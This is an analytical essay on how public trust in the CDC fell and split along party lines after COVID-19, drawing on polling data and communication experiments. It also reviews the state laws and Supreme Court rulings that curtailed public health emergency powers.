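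Public health experts had answered similar charges before the book appeared. Gostin said the agencies had faced "unconscionable political pressure", and Frieden blamed confusing guidance partly on poor data and on clearance by HHS and the White House. The record of 2020 supports what they said about political pressure. But this doesn't answer the complaint about costs, because nothing in that record suggests that the White House, which was pressing for schools to open that summer, stopped CDC from warning about the harm of closed schools.

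Drum, writing a year before the book, blames party politics instead. He notes that CDC never recommended closing parks and playgrounds, and that local officials were mostly responsible for those closures. He also argues that Trump and his allies spread far more misinformation than any scientist. Some of Lee's evidence supports him. Republican states kept their stay-at-home orders for about 30 days on average and Democratic states for about 73, and a school district's partisanship was the best predictor of whether it reopened its schools. Everyone had heard the same mistaken advice, so the mistakes alone can't explain why the response split along party lines. They do help explain why attacks on the agencies were believable, and even Drum calls the early mask advice "somewhat disingenuous".

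Macedo and Lee are right that officials should have set out the harms of closures and tolerated more argument about them. Their broader case against the measures remains unproven, and it was elected politicians of both parties who adopted them.

Other value judgments also caused resentment. Reason points out that Frieden, by then out of government, endorsed mass protests against racial injustice two months after urging a slow reopening, while officials were keeping families from funerals. There is a case for both positions, since the protests were outdoors, but epidemiology can't establish that a protest matters more than a funeral. Reason's complaint that CDC made the elderly wait for vaccines behind essential workers is less fair. In December 2020 ACIP put people aged 75 and over in the same group as frontline workers such as teachers. Among the elderly, only those aged 65 to 74 came after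 that group. The committee had also published the ethical principles behind its choices, so critics could examine them.

### What openness costs

Officials often hide uncertainty because they fear that doubt will put people off. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether it does in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), with more than 13,000 participants, half of them American and half Danish. In preregistered experiments, participants read descriptions of a vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good, neutral or bad features.

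The fear was partly justified. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing either, and it reduced trust and encouraged conspiracy theories, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Petersen argues that trust matters more in the long run, because authorities will need it for the next vaccine or crisis. That seems plausible, though the experiments measured what people said after reading a text, not what they did a year later.

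A smaller British trial, *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022), showed 328 adults a government announcement about vaccine effectiveness, worded with either certainty or uncertainty, and then gave them conflicting information. This sequence is close to what happened with vaccines and transmission in 2021. Participants who had read the confident version lost more trust and more of their intention to get vaccinated. Both differences were modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and the sample was small enough that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to fairly large.

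Officials can also express too much doubt. In 2025 CDC rewrote its information on vaccines and autism to say that a link could not be ruled out. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) reports an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans, in which some read the old wording and others the new. Those who read the new wording thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the health authority less. The new wording was misleading because research on vaccines and autism is fairly clear-cut, whereas it would have been accurate to tell the public in February 2020 that nobody knew how well masks worked.

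## How trust in the agencies split by party

In April 2019, 64 percent of Americans, including 70 percent of Republicans, told Gallup that CDC was doing an excellent or good job. By September 2021, the figure had fallen to 40 percent nationally and 16 percent among Republicans. Adkins (2026), in *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*, reports that the national rating stayed at 40 or 41 percent until 2024, then dropped to 31 percent in 2025 and 26 percent in September 2026, the lowest on record. The drop after 2024 was mostly among Democrats. CDC's own errors can't explain why the earlier fall was so much steeper among Republicans, much less why Democrats later turned against the agency.

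### What the pollsters asked

Gallup asks people to rate an agency's performance as excellent, good, only fair or poor. Two other long-running survey series measure trust with differently worded questions, and their results are hard to reconcile at first.

In *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025), the health policy nonprofit KFF reported a steady decline in the share of people who trust the agency "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable information. The share fell from 85 percent at the start of the pandemic to 57 percent in July 2025. It was 47 percent in a January 2026 poll of 1,426 adults, with a margin of error of 3 points (KFF 2026). However, the early question was about the coronavirus, and the recent ones are about vaccines.

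*One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, a public health charity, gives the share of people who trust CDC's recommendations "to improve health in general" either "a great deal" or "somewhat". That share was 74 percent in February 2022, 77 and 78 percent in two 2023 polls, and 77 percent in March 2025. It fell to 50 percent in a poll of 2,205 adults conducted between March 19 and April 1, 2026. Between the 2025 and 2026 polls, the share answering "a great deal" fell from 38 to 12 percent, while the share answering "somewhat" hardly changed.

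### Whether the pandemic itself cost trust

Taken alone, the Harvard numbers suggest that the CDC kept its reputation through the pandemic and lost it after the change of government in 2025, while KFF's suggest that trust had been falling since 2020.

The Harvard and Gallup results differ mostly because the two series start at different times. Harvard's begins in February 2022, two years into the pandemic, so it can't show a loss that had already happened. Gallup asked the same question before and after that loss, and found a steep fall between 2019 and 2021, followed by a flat stretch until 2024 that Harvard also measured.

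KFF's 85 percent is a poor baseline for a different reason. It dates from the first weeks of a frightening epidemic, when people may well have rallied to the agency in charge. KFF's president, Drew Altman, compared it with the latest figure in KFF (2026), but the earlier figure measures trust in CDC's information about the coronavirus and the later one measures trust in its information about vaccines. Some people presumably trusted CDC on one and not the other. Trust surely fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

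The levels aren't comparable between pollsters either. KFF's question, whether people trust CDC to make the right recommendations on health, is close to Harvard's. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2025) gives 66 percent for June 2023 and 61 percent for January 2025, while Harvard got 77 percent in July 2023. Perhaps Harvard's "somewhat" is an easier answer to give than KFF's "a fair amount". Gallup's question is harsher than both because it asks people to rate the agency's work, and a person can think an agency is doing a mediocre job and still take its advice. Only 19 percent of Republicans gave CDC a good rating in 2024, yet 63 percent of Republicans told Harvard in March 2025 that they trusted its recommendations at least somewhat.

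The early fall in CDC's Gallup rating is harder to interpret because the country changed presidents between the two polls. Gallup (2021) found that ratings of the Central Intelligence Agency had dropped by 19 points since 2019, and those of the Internal Revenue Service and the Department of Homeland Security by 13 each, though none of them set the rules on masks. CDC's 24-point drop was the largest Gallup listed for these agencies, but a good part of it may have come from a general decline in opinion of government. FDA, which had authorized the vaccines, lost only 4 points, though it had started from a much lower rating of 44 percent.

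CDC lost a large share of its standing between 2019 and 2021, almost entirely among Republicans. The pandemic explains some of that loss but probably not all of it. In Gallup's figures, CDC lost the support of most Republicans within about two and a half years and won back almost none of them in the next three. Republican approval was 16 percent in 2021 and 19 percent in 2024. These figures suggest a worse prospect for other technical bodies than Harvard's flat line, which by itself would suggest that such a body could survive a crisis well enough as long as politicians left its leadership alone.

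### The change of sides

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr. health secretary, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell sharply among Democrats and independents but changed little among Republicans. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) reports that between spring 2025 and spring 2026, trust fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 percent among independents, while among Republicans it went from 63 to 67 percent. The Republican rise is small enough to be chance. The 2025 wave, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation's *A View from 100 Days* (2025), covered 1,376 Republicans and the 2026 wave 895, and samples of that size can easily differ by 4 points even if opinion has not changed.

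The questionnaire may have exaggerated this 58-point fall in one year. The 2026 interviewers asked people how much they had trusted CDC before Trump took office, then whether new leadership under Trump had made them trust federal health agencies more or less, and only then how much they trusted CDC now. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, objected to this order in *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* (Grabenstein, 2026), saying that two openly political questions make partisan answers to the next one more likely. Her own center's poll that March found that about six in ten Americans considered CDC trustworthy.

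KFF's results partly support her. The share of Democrats who trusted CDC on vaccines fell from 88 percent in September 2023 to 55 percent in January 2026, when it was still higher than the share of Republicans (43 percent) or independents (46 percent). By July 2026, Democrats and Republicans were about level, according to KFF's (2026) polling dashboard. KFF's and Harvard's results may differ partly because Harvard counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it, while KFF leaves them out of its party figures.

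Question order can't explain the whole fall, though. Gallup, which asks about CDC in a list of agencies, found positive ratings among Democrats and those leaning Democratic at 65 percent in 2024, 34 percent in 2025 and 20 percent in 2026. Republicans went from 19 percent to 32 percent over the same two years. In 2024, Democrats had rated CDC more highly by 46 points, and by 2026 Republicans did by 12. (Gallup put the CDC question to only about 600 people, so the exact size of that 12-point lead means little.)

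The CDC lost far more supporters than it gained. In Gallup's polls, it lost 45 points among Democrats and gained 13 among Republicans. In KFF's polls, Republican trust rose from 40 percent in 2023 to 51 percent in April 2025, then fell to 43 percent by January 2026. Kennedy had said cutting the number of vaccines recommended for all children would "rebuild trust in public health". Among people who had heard at least something about that change, 53 percent told KFF it made them trust the health agencies less, and 14 percent said it made them trust the agencies more. About half of the Republicans in this group said it made no difference.

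When Harvard asked about past trust in 2026, 52 percent of Republicans recalled having trusted CDC before Trump took office, although 63 percent had said in March 2025 that they trusted it. Republican trust may have already started to recover by the March 2025 poll, two months after the inauguration, in which case the true Republican gain was larger than the reported 4 points. Or people may have adjusted their memories to fit their present views.

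### Who moved the average

Overall trust is a weighted average. Multiply each group's share of the population by the percentage of that group who trust the agency, and add up the results:

overall trust = (share of Democrats × their trust) + (share of independents × their trust) + (share of Republicans × their trust)

If the groups' shares stay fixed, each group's contribution to the overall change is its share times its own change. The table shows this calculation for the Harvard figures, using illustrative shares of 30, 40 and 30 percent.

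| Group | Share | Trust in 2025 | Trust in 2026 | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | 92% | 34% | −17.4 points |
| Independents | 40% | 77% | 47% | −12.0 points |
| Republicans | 30% | 63% | 67% | +1.2 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 77.3% | 49.1% | −28.2 points |

The totals are close to the published 77 and 50 percent. Based on these shares, Democrats account for about three-fifths of the loss of trust and independents for the rest, with Republicans offsetting a small part of it.

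Those shares are wrong for the Harvard poll, which counts independents who lean toward a party as part of that party. They resemble how Americans describe themselves when a pollster first asks, as in the KFF (2026) topline of 27 percent Democrats, 38 percent independents and 28 percent Republicans. The Harvard sample was about 43 percent Democratic, 17 percent independent and 41 percent Republican before weighting. With the Harvard shares, Democrats contribute a loss of about 25 points and independents only 5. The total hardly changes, but the fall now appears to come overwhelmingly from Democrats. The share of the fall attributed to independents therefore depends on whom the pollster counts as independent.

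The same arithmetic shows how a steady average can hide large shifts within each party. In September 2023, 63 percent of Americans trusted CDC on vaccines, according to KFF data reported by TechTarget. In April 2025 the figure was 59 percent, which KFF described as similar. Over that period, trust fell from 88 to 70 percent among Democrats and rose from 40 to 51 percent among Republicans. If each party makes up 30 percent of the public, the Democratic fall lowers the average by 5.4 points and the Republican rise adds 3.3, for a net drop of about 2 points before counting independents. Trust in FDA followed the same pattern. WYDaily (2025) reports that it fell from 86 to 67 percent among Democrats and rose from 42 to 52 percent among Republicans, while overall trust fell only from 61 to 57 percent.

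In April 2025, overall trust barely changed because it rose in one party while falling in the other. An agency that tracked only its overall rating would have missed this shift, so a stable average is reassuring only if trust is also stable within each party.

### Why trust followed party

An elite cue is a signal from a party leader or other prominent figure to supporters about what to think of an issue or institution. In *Elite Cues and the Rapid Decline in Trust in Science Agencies on COVID-19* (2021), Lawrence Hamilton and Thomas Safford argued that such cues were important, using repeated surveys of New Hampshire residents during 2020. Trust in the CDC for information about the virus began high among supporters of both parties, then fell quickly among Republicans as Trump and his allies went from praising the agency to criticizing it.

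The study's most useful finding is that Republican trust fell while a Republican was president, so the drop can't simply have been a reaction to losing the White House. But the surveys can't separate the effect of the criticism from that of everything else that happened in those months, including the reversal on masks and the orders that closed businesses. Republicans may have disliked the closures themselves and lost trust in CDC without any prompting. The surveys also covered only New Hampshire, a small state, so the results may not hold elsewhere.

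*Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies across countries* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) isolated the effect of who proposes a policy in an experiment with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United States. Participants judged the same pandemic policies, but the researchers randomly varied whether the policies came from politicians on the participant's own side, politicians on the other side, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. In general, people supported a policy more when their own side proposed it than when the other side did. Proposals from experts and coalitions won wider support. The United States was not exceptionally polarized compared with the other countries.

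This is good evidence that a politician's name alone can divide opinion on a health measure. It is weaker evidence about trust in CDC, since the study measured support for a policy on a questionnaire after a single exposure. The encouraging result about experts also depends on the researchers having described them as nonpartisan. By 2021 many Republicans no longer saw CDC that way, so an announcement from CDC might have affected them more like one from an opposing politician.

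The speed of the change in 2025 is further evidence that people were responding to cues. In March, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2025) found that 44 percent of adults expected to trust federal health recommendations less under the new leaders, and 28 percent expected to trust them more. By April, trust in CDC on vaccines had fallen 18 points among Democrats since 2023 and risen 11 points among Republicans. The administration did not start changing the childhood vaccine schedule until October, so people were reacting to who was in charge and what they expected those leaders to do. That could have been reasonable, since Kennedy had been a prominent critic of vaccines for years. Democrats' trust fell further over the following winter, after the administration had made actual decisions. When KFF asked about the schedule change in January 2026, 80 percent of the Democrats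 who had heard about it said it made them trust the health agencies less.

The partisan split also extended beyond CDC. Gallup (2023) found that Democrats, whose party then held the White House, rated 15 of 16 federal agencies more positively than Republicans did. Most of those agencies had nothing to do with vaccines, so some of the distrust of CDC that pollsters record is probably distrust of whoever runs the government.

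It is also unclear how well these answers measure trust. In April 2025, 74 percent of Republicans told KFF that they trusted Trump for reliable information about vaccines, and 73 percent said the same of Kennedy, nearly as many as trusted their own doctor. In his column *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, Altman suggested that for many respondents any question can become a test of party loyalty. If he is right, some of the swings in these polls reflect people showing support for their party, and their behavior may have changed much less than their answers.

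### The reasons people give

In *Trust in US Federal, State, and Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19* (2023), SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues asked 4,208 adults why they trusted or distrusted the agencies. They ran the survey, the first poll in the Harvard series, in February 2022. People with a great deal of trust said that the agencies had followed the science, given clear advice and supplied protective resources, but mostly didn't credit them with controlling the virus. People with less trust mainly said that politics had influenced the recommendations and that the advice was inconsistent. The least trusting also complained of influence from private companies and of excessive restrictions, and had little trust in government generally.

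On this evidence, people more readily forgive an agency for failing to stop an epidemic than for seeming political or contradicting itself. Both complaints had a basis in fact, since the White House edited CDC's guidance in 2020 and the advice on masks changed more than once.

But the reasons people give for losing trust are weak evidence of what caused it. Somebody who turned against CDC because a favorite politician did is unlikely to say so, and "political influence" is a respectable reason to pick from a list. The phrase is also ambiguous, since in February 2022 a Democrat might have meant interference by Trump and a Republican interference by Biden. A single survey can't show whether people noticed the inconsistencies before or after they lost trust.

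The 2026 polls give another reason to doubt that perceived political influence drove distrust. If it did, people who saw a lot of it should have trusted CDC less. In the Harvard poll, 54 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations, yet 67 percent of Republicans trusted CDC's recommendations. In January, KFF found that only 33 percent of Republicans and 41 percent of Democrats had at least some confidence that the health agencies could act without outside interference. Most people in both parties doubt the agencies' independence, but Republicans seem to mind outside influence less when they like the people exerting it.

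Trust also fell for reasons other than party. According to SSRS, trust in the FDA's recommendations fell from 65 to 53 percent between June 2023 and January 2025, before Trump took office. Over the same period, trust in state and local health officials fell from 64 to 54 percent, and even people's trust in their own doctor fell from 93 to 85 percent. In the Harvard polls, trust in state health departments, which Kennedy doesn't run, also fell from 80 to 66 percent between 2025 and 2026.

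### Trust, vaccination and deaths

Party and vaccination were closely linked in the pandemic. Altman writes that party affiliation predicted people's attitudes and behavior on COVID-19 more consistently than anything else KFF measured. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) matched records of about 538,000 deaths to voter registrations and estimated how far deaths exceeded the number expected without the pandemic. They found no significant difference between the parties before all adults could get a vaccine, but from May to December 2021 the excess death rate was 43 percent higher among Republicans than among Democrats.

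The gap's timing and its concentration in counties with lower vaccination rates suggest that differences in vaccination were responsible. But the researchers didn't know who had been vaccinated, and they didn't measure trust. Republicans and Democrats also differed in other ways, such as how careful they were about meeting indoors. The study is decent evidence that partisan behavior led to deaths after vaccines arrived, but it can't show how many of the people who died would have taken a vaccine if they had trusted CDC more.

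The best-known estimate for trust itself compares countries. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022) analyzed 177 countries and territories in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* and found fewer infections where people trusted the government, and especially each other. Among countries rich enough to have plenty of doses, the more trusting ones also had higher vaccine coverage. The Collaborators estimated that, if the associations with infections were causal, there would have been about 13 percent fewer infections worldwide if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40 percent fewer if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in other people. Causality is a big assumption, since trusting countries tend to differ from others in many ways, and neither estimate is about trust in a health agency.

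The American polls of 2026 suggest that the link between trust in CDC and support for vaccines depends heavily on circumstances. Trust in CDC's recommendations fell by 27 points in a year, while support for requiring schoolchildren to be vaccinated fell only from 79 to 77 percent. The share of adults calling childhood vaccines "very safe" fell more, from 63 to 57 percent, but was still above its 2019 level of 54 percent. Democrats, who now trusted CDC least, were the most favorable to vaccines: 91 percent supported the school requirement, against 65 percent of Republicans. People who distrusted CDC in 2021 usually doubted the vaccines it recommended, but by 2026 many of those who distrusted it thought it recommended too few.

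When people stop trusting an agency, what they do depends on whom they listen to instead. Jamieson told Grabenstein that Americans once didn't have to choose between CDC and the medical associations, because both gave the same advice. In her center's March 2026 poll, around three-quarters or more said they would probably trust the American Heart Association and two doctors' groups, the American Medical Association and the American Academy of Pediatrics. People who had lost faith in CDC could turn to those organizations for advice on routine childhood vaccines, on which doctors had decades of evidence. With a new virus, the organizations would have to rely on CDC for much of the early data.

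## New laws and court rulings that limited health powers

While Republicans were losing trust in the CDC, legislators and judges began to limit what health officials could order. The new state laws mostly restricted governors and health departments, which had issued nearly all the orders people resented. Court rulings limited the CDC's own powers.

Between January 1, 2021 and May 20, 2022, state legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority and enacted 191 of them, in 43 states and the District of Columbia. These totals come from the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023), a study by researchers at Temple University, and they are easy to misread. The Network for Public Health Law's *State Laws Limiting Public Health Protections*, a report that strongly opposes the new laws, describes the 1,500-odd bills as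 attempts to limit what officials can do. But Temple also counted bills that gave officials more power. Of the enacted laws, 17 expanded emergency authority and 65 contracted it. Another 163 regulated the use of specific measures such as mask mandates, and 30 overrode local governments' use of them. (Those numbers add up to more than 191 because one law can do several things.)

Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted 21 states that had enacted laws since January 2021 limiting emergency health orders by the governor, the state health agency or a state health official. They included only laws in force by May 20, 2022.

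KHN's *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, a news investigation from September 2021, counts at least 26 states. KHN, a health news service, searched more broadly than Temple, looking for laws passed since the beginning of the pandemic that permanently weakened the power of any level of government to protect public health. The dates don't explain the gap, since Temple's count was still only 19 two months later, according to Moran-McCabe's 2021 edition of the same brief. In Iowa, for example, the legislature barred schools from requiring masks, which KHN includes in its review, but the Center for Public Health Law Research lists Iowa among the few places where nobody had introduced a bill to limit the state executive's emergency authority. Temple's count of 21 is more useful for judging whether a governor could act quickly in the next epidemic, and KHN's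 count of 26 for judging how far the backlash spread.

### What the laws do

Many of the new laws set time limits on emergency powers. Most states already had such limits before the pandemic, usually 30 or 60 days, but a governor could typically renew an emergency repeatedly. *Emergency powers and the pandemic*, by Davis, Dedon and colleagues, describes how several legislatures took over the decision to renew. In Montana, an emergency now ends after 21 days unless a majority of both chambers extends it. Wyoming sets a 10-day limit on any order that restricts people's movement or activities. In Kentucky, orders that restrict schools, businesses or worship lapse after 30 days unless the legislature approves them.

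Legislatures also gave themselves a veto over individual health orders. At least 41 states and territories already gave legislators some role in emergencies, most often the power to end one, but the new laws covered particular decisions by health officials. Arkansas and Kansas let a council of legislators revoke state health orders, and Utah requires its health department to give legislators 24 hours' notice before issuing an order that will last more than 30 days.

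KHN traced dozens of bills to a model text from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group backed by corporations. But the 21 states include New York and New Jersey, where Democrats controlled the legislature. New York's legislators gave themselves the power to end an emergency by resolution. New Jersey required that COVID-19 orders be no stricter than CDC's recommendations. This meant that whoever controlled CDC's guidance also controlled how strict New Jersey's orders could be, though the limit probably seemed safe and scientific in 2021.

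Other laws ban or nearly ban a particular measure. North Dakota's state health officer can no longer require masks. Montana forbids most employers to require vaccination against any disease, with exceptions for some facilities, such as nursing homes. Tennessee allows public bodies to require masks only if the governor has declared a COVID-19 emergency and the 14-day infection rate has reached 1,000 per 100,000 residents.

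The Network for Public Health Law considers Tennessee's threshold so high that it amounts to a ban, because the state's seven-day rate had never reached 1,000 before the Omicron wave. That comparison seems wrong, because a seven-day rate of a little over 500 would be enough if the law counts every infection over 14 days. The law is still a poor tool for controlling an epidemic, since it permits a mask rule only after the wave that the rule might have slowed is already large.

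The remaining laws move decisions from local health officers to elected boards. Idaho's county commissioners can veto countywide health orders, and in Kansas and Tennessee school boards now decide whether to close schools. Indiana went further. During an emergency declared by the governor, the county or city's elected body must approve any local order that is stricter than the governor's or covers something the governor's doesn't. It must also approve legal action to enforce an order and the appointment of a local health officer. David Welsh, the health officer in Ripley County, told KHN that people immediately stopped calling him to report violations because they knew the commissioners could overrule him.

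### Ohio's Senate Bill 22

Ohio combined most of these approaches in one law, Senate Bill 22. Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, vetoed it, and the Republican legislature overrode his veto in March 2021.

Ohio's governor can still declare an emergency as soon as a new virus reaches the state, but the legislature can end it after 30 days, and it expires after 90 days unless the legislature extends it. During the emergency, legislators can also cancel any order the state health department issues to control the disease. This takes a concurrent resolution, which both chambers must pass and the governor can't veto. The department then can't take the same or a similar action for 60 days. A new committee of legislators oversees the department's work and can subpoena witnesses and documents.

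Local health boards lost more power. They can quarantine or isolate only people medically diagnosed with the disease and people who have been in direct contact with a diagnosed person. Except in very limited circumstances, they can't prohibit gatherings or close schools. Anyone who successfully challenges an emergency rule in court can recover attorney's fees.

Under the law, the governor and the health department still issue emergency orders, and they have a month before the legislature can end the emergency. The law therefore doesn't require legislators to issue and monitor orders in real time, which the Network for Public Health Law objects they can't do. The 60-day bar on reissuing a canceled order is harder to defend. Legislators might reasonably cancel an order when infections are low, and the department couldn't reinstate it if infections surged three weeks later.

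The quarantine clause looks like the most dangerous part of Ohio's new law. In February 2020, while CDC's test kits were failing, doctors could diagnose very few people with COVID-19. Had the law been in force then, a local board facing an obvious cluster of sick people might have had no diagnosed patient whose contacts it could quarantine.

### How much judges had deferred

For more than a century, the main precedent on public health powers was *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox outbreak, the health board of Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a power that state law gave local boards to require residents to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined $5. The US Supreme Court upheld the fine. It reasoned that individual liberty is subject to "manifold restraints" for the common good, and that judges should step in only if a health measure has no real relation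 to public health or plainly violates a constitutional right. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many judges cited *Jacobson* when they upheld lockdown orders.

*Jacobson* was mainly a case about rights, however. Many people who sued in 2020 and 2021 argued instead that no legislature had given the official who issued the order the power to do so. A judge can accept that argument without contradicting *Jacobson*.

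The Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm* was an early example. In April 2020 Andrea Palm, the state's top health official, ordered everyone in Wisconsin to stay home, banned nonessential travel and closed nonessential businesses. Violators faced up to 30 days in jail. Palm relied on a statute that let her department close schools, forbid public gatherings and take "all emergency measures" necessary to control communicable diseases. The Republican-controlled legislature sued, and on May 13 the court voted four to three to strike down everything in the order except its closure of schools.

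The majority reasoned that Palm's order was a "rule" because it applied to everyone in the state, and that state law required her to follow a set procedure for making rules, with legislative oversight, even in an emergency. It also found that the order went beyond the statute, which it refused to read as a grant of almost unlimited power. The dissenters thought the legislature had plainly authorized emergency orders as well as rules. One of them, Justice Brian Hagedorn, argued that an order tied to a single outbreak isn't a general rule.

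Making an emergency rule in Wisconsin takes at least two weeks, according to *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, a briefing by the legislature's own lawyers (Henning and Grosz, 2020). That is a long time in the first wave of an epidemic. The legislature itself had asked for a short delay so that Palm's department could write a replacement, but the ruling took effect at once. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack later applied the same reasoning to an October 2020 order that limited crowds in indoor public places to a quarter of capacity.

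Courts in other states split over governors' emergency powers. Michigan's supreme court ruled in October 2020 that Governor Gretchen Whitmer could not extend the state of emergency without the legislature's approval, but governors won similar cases in Kentucky, Illinois, Minnesota and North Carolina, according to the state government news service Stateline (2021).

The US Supreme Court became less deferential to states in cases about religious rights. In May 2020 it voted five to four not to block California's limits on church attendance, and Chief Justice John Roberts cited *Jacobson* in explaining why. That November, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a new five-justice majority blocked New York's limits on worship.

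*Tandon v. Newsom* completed the change in April 2021. California's governor had used his emergency powers to limit gatherings in private homes to three households, and the plaintiffs wanted to hold Bible study and worship at home. The Court blocked the limit under the First Amendment, again five to four. It held that a state must meet the strictest constitutional test whenever it treats "any comparable secular activity" more favorably than religious exercise, and California was letting larger groups mix in shops and hair salons. The dissenters argued that the state had treated religious and secular gatherings in homes alike. Nearly every lockdown has exceptions, at least for food shops, so after *Tandon* a state can rarely limit worship without justifying those exceptions.

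Still, these decisions give a somewhat exaggerated picture of how often courts ruled against health measures. In reviews cited by the Network for Public Health Law, the legal scholar Wendy Parmet found in 2020 and 2021 that judges had upheld the measures in most cases, including most of those about religion.

### The eviction order and the major questions doctrine

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions from federally supported homes for 120 days. It let the ban lapse in July, and in September CDC imposed a broader one covering rental homes nationwide. Congress extended CDC's order for one month, and CDC then extended it three times on its own. In June 2021 the Supreme Court narrowly declined to lift the order. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that it was unlawful but would soon expire. It expired on July 31, and three days later CDC issued a nearly identical order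 limited to counties with high COVID-19 transmission.

On August 26, 2021, the U.S. Supreme Court ended the CDC's ban on evictions in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, with three justices dissenting. The CDC had relied on its power under Section 361 to make "necessary" regulations. The majority interpreted that word in light of the measures the statute lists after it, such as fumigation, which all act directly on the disease. It reasoned that evictions affect the spread between states much less directly, because they do so only if evicted tenants move to another state while infected.

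The majority also argued that, even if the statute were ambiguous, Congress must "speak clearly" when it gives an agency powers of vast economic and political significance. This is the major questions doctrine, a name the Court first adopted in a majority opinion in 2022, in a case about power plants. Judges normally look for the best reading of a statute. Under the doctrine, they first consider how big the claimed power is. If it is very big, the agency loses unless Congress clearly authorized that kind of action, even if the agency's reading of the statute is plausible.

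To show how significant the eviction ban was, the majority cited the 6 to 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, the nearly $50 billion in federal rental aid, and the states' traditional control over landlords and tenants. It also noted that no earlier regulation under Section 361 had come close in scale. The majority saw no limit to the power CDC was claiming. It asked whether CDC could also order free grocery delivery for the sick if it could ban evictions because they might spread disease.

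Justice Stephen Breyer's dissent makes a better case for CDC than the majority's tone suggests. Section 361 undisputedly allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. Its list of measures ends with "other measures", and one of the law's drafters had testified that the list was there to authorize inspections and other steps needed to enforce quarantine. Congress had also extended the eviction moratorium while citing Section 361, which would be odd if it thought CDC had no such power. But Breyer had no real answer when the majority asked whether CDC could also mandate free grocery delivery. CDC had also renewed the moratorium after Justice Kavanaugh, whose vote had saved it, said that only Congress could extend it, and the agency lost a good deal of its legal credibility over a housing policy.

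### Two vaccine mandates

The doctrine mattered more in January 2022, when the Court ruled on two vaccine mandates on the same day.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had told employers with 100 or more staff to require workers either to get vaccinated or to wear masks and take weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million workers. OSHA relied on a provision of its 1970 statute that allows emergency standards without the usual public consultation if employees face "grave danger" from "new hazards" and the standard is necessary to protect them.

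In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, the Court put the rule on hold by six votes to three. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the majority reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to regulate dangers at work, while COVID-19 is a danger everywhere. OSHA had never adopted such a broad public health measure in its half century of existence, and the majority held that it needed clear permission from Congress to impose one on 84 million people. OSHA could still write narrower rules for jobs with special risks. The three dissenters answered that the virus was new, gravely dangerous and common in workplaces, and that nothing in the statute excludes hazards that also exist elsewhere. The government had estimated that the rule would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, but the majority said it was up to elected officials to weigh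 lives against costs.

In *Biden v. Missouri*, the Court let the other mandate take effect by five votes to four. The health secretary had required staff vaccination at hospitals and other facilities that take money from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programs for older and poorer Americans. The rule covered about 10 million workers and allowed medical and religious exemptions. The statute lets the secretary set conditions that are necessary for patients' health and safety, and the majority thought that protecting patients from infection by staff "fits neatly" within that language. The National Association of Attorneys General notes that the secretary had long imposed rules on infection control and staff qualifications, and that health workers were used to vaccine requirements. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, called the government's legal basis a "hodgepodge" of minor provisions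 and said Congress would have authorized such a mandate explicitly if it had wanted one.

Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. They presumably distinguished the cases by how closely each mandate matched the agency's ordinary work. That distinction is sensible, but the cases also show how much the doctrine leaves to a judge's discretion. The health secretary's mandate was also unprecedented and affected 10 million people, yet the majority didn't demand the same explicit permission. Howe, in *Fractured court blocks vaccine-or-test requirement for large workplaces*, describes the underlying dispute as one over who should decide. Justice Neil Gorsuch favored Congress and the states, while the dissenters favored OSHA because, unlike the court, it has expertise and answers to an elected president. Any agency that applies an old statute to a new problem, as one trying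 to regulate AI would, now has to guess which of these views will prevail.

### Masks on planes

The last big federal case concerned a measure much closer to CDC's traditional work. In early 2021, under President Biden, CDC again relied on Section 361 to issue the mask requirement for public transport that the Trump administration had blocked. It covered planes, trains, buses, airports and stations.

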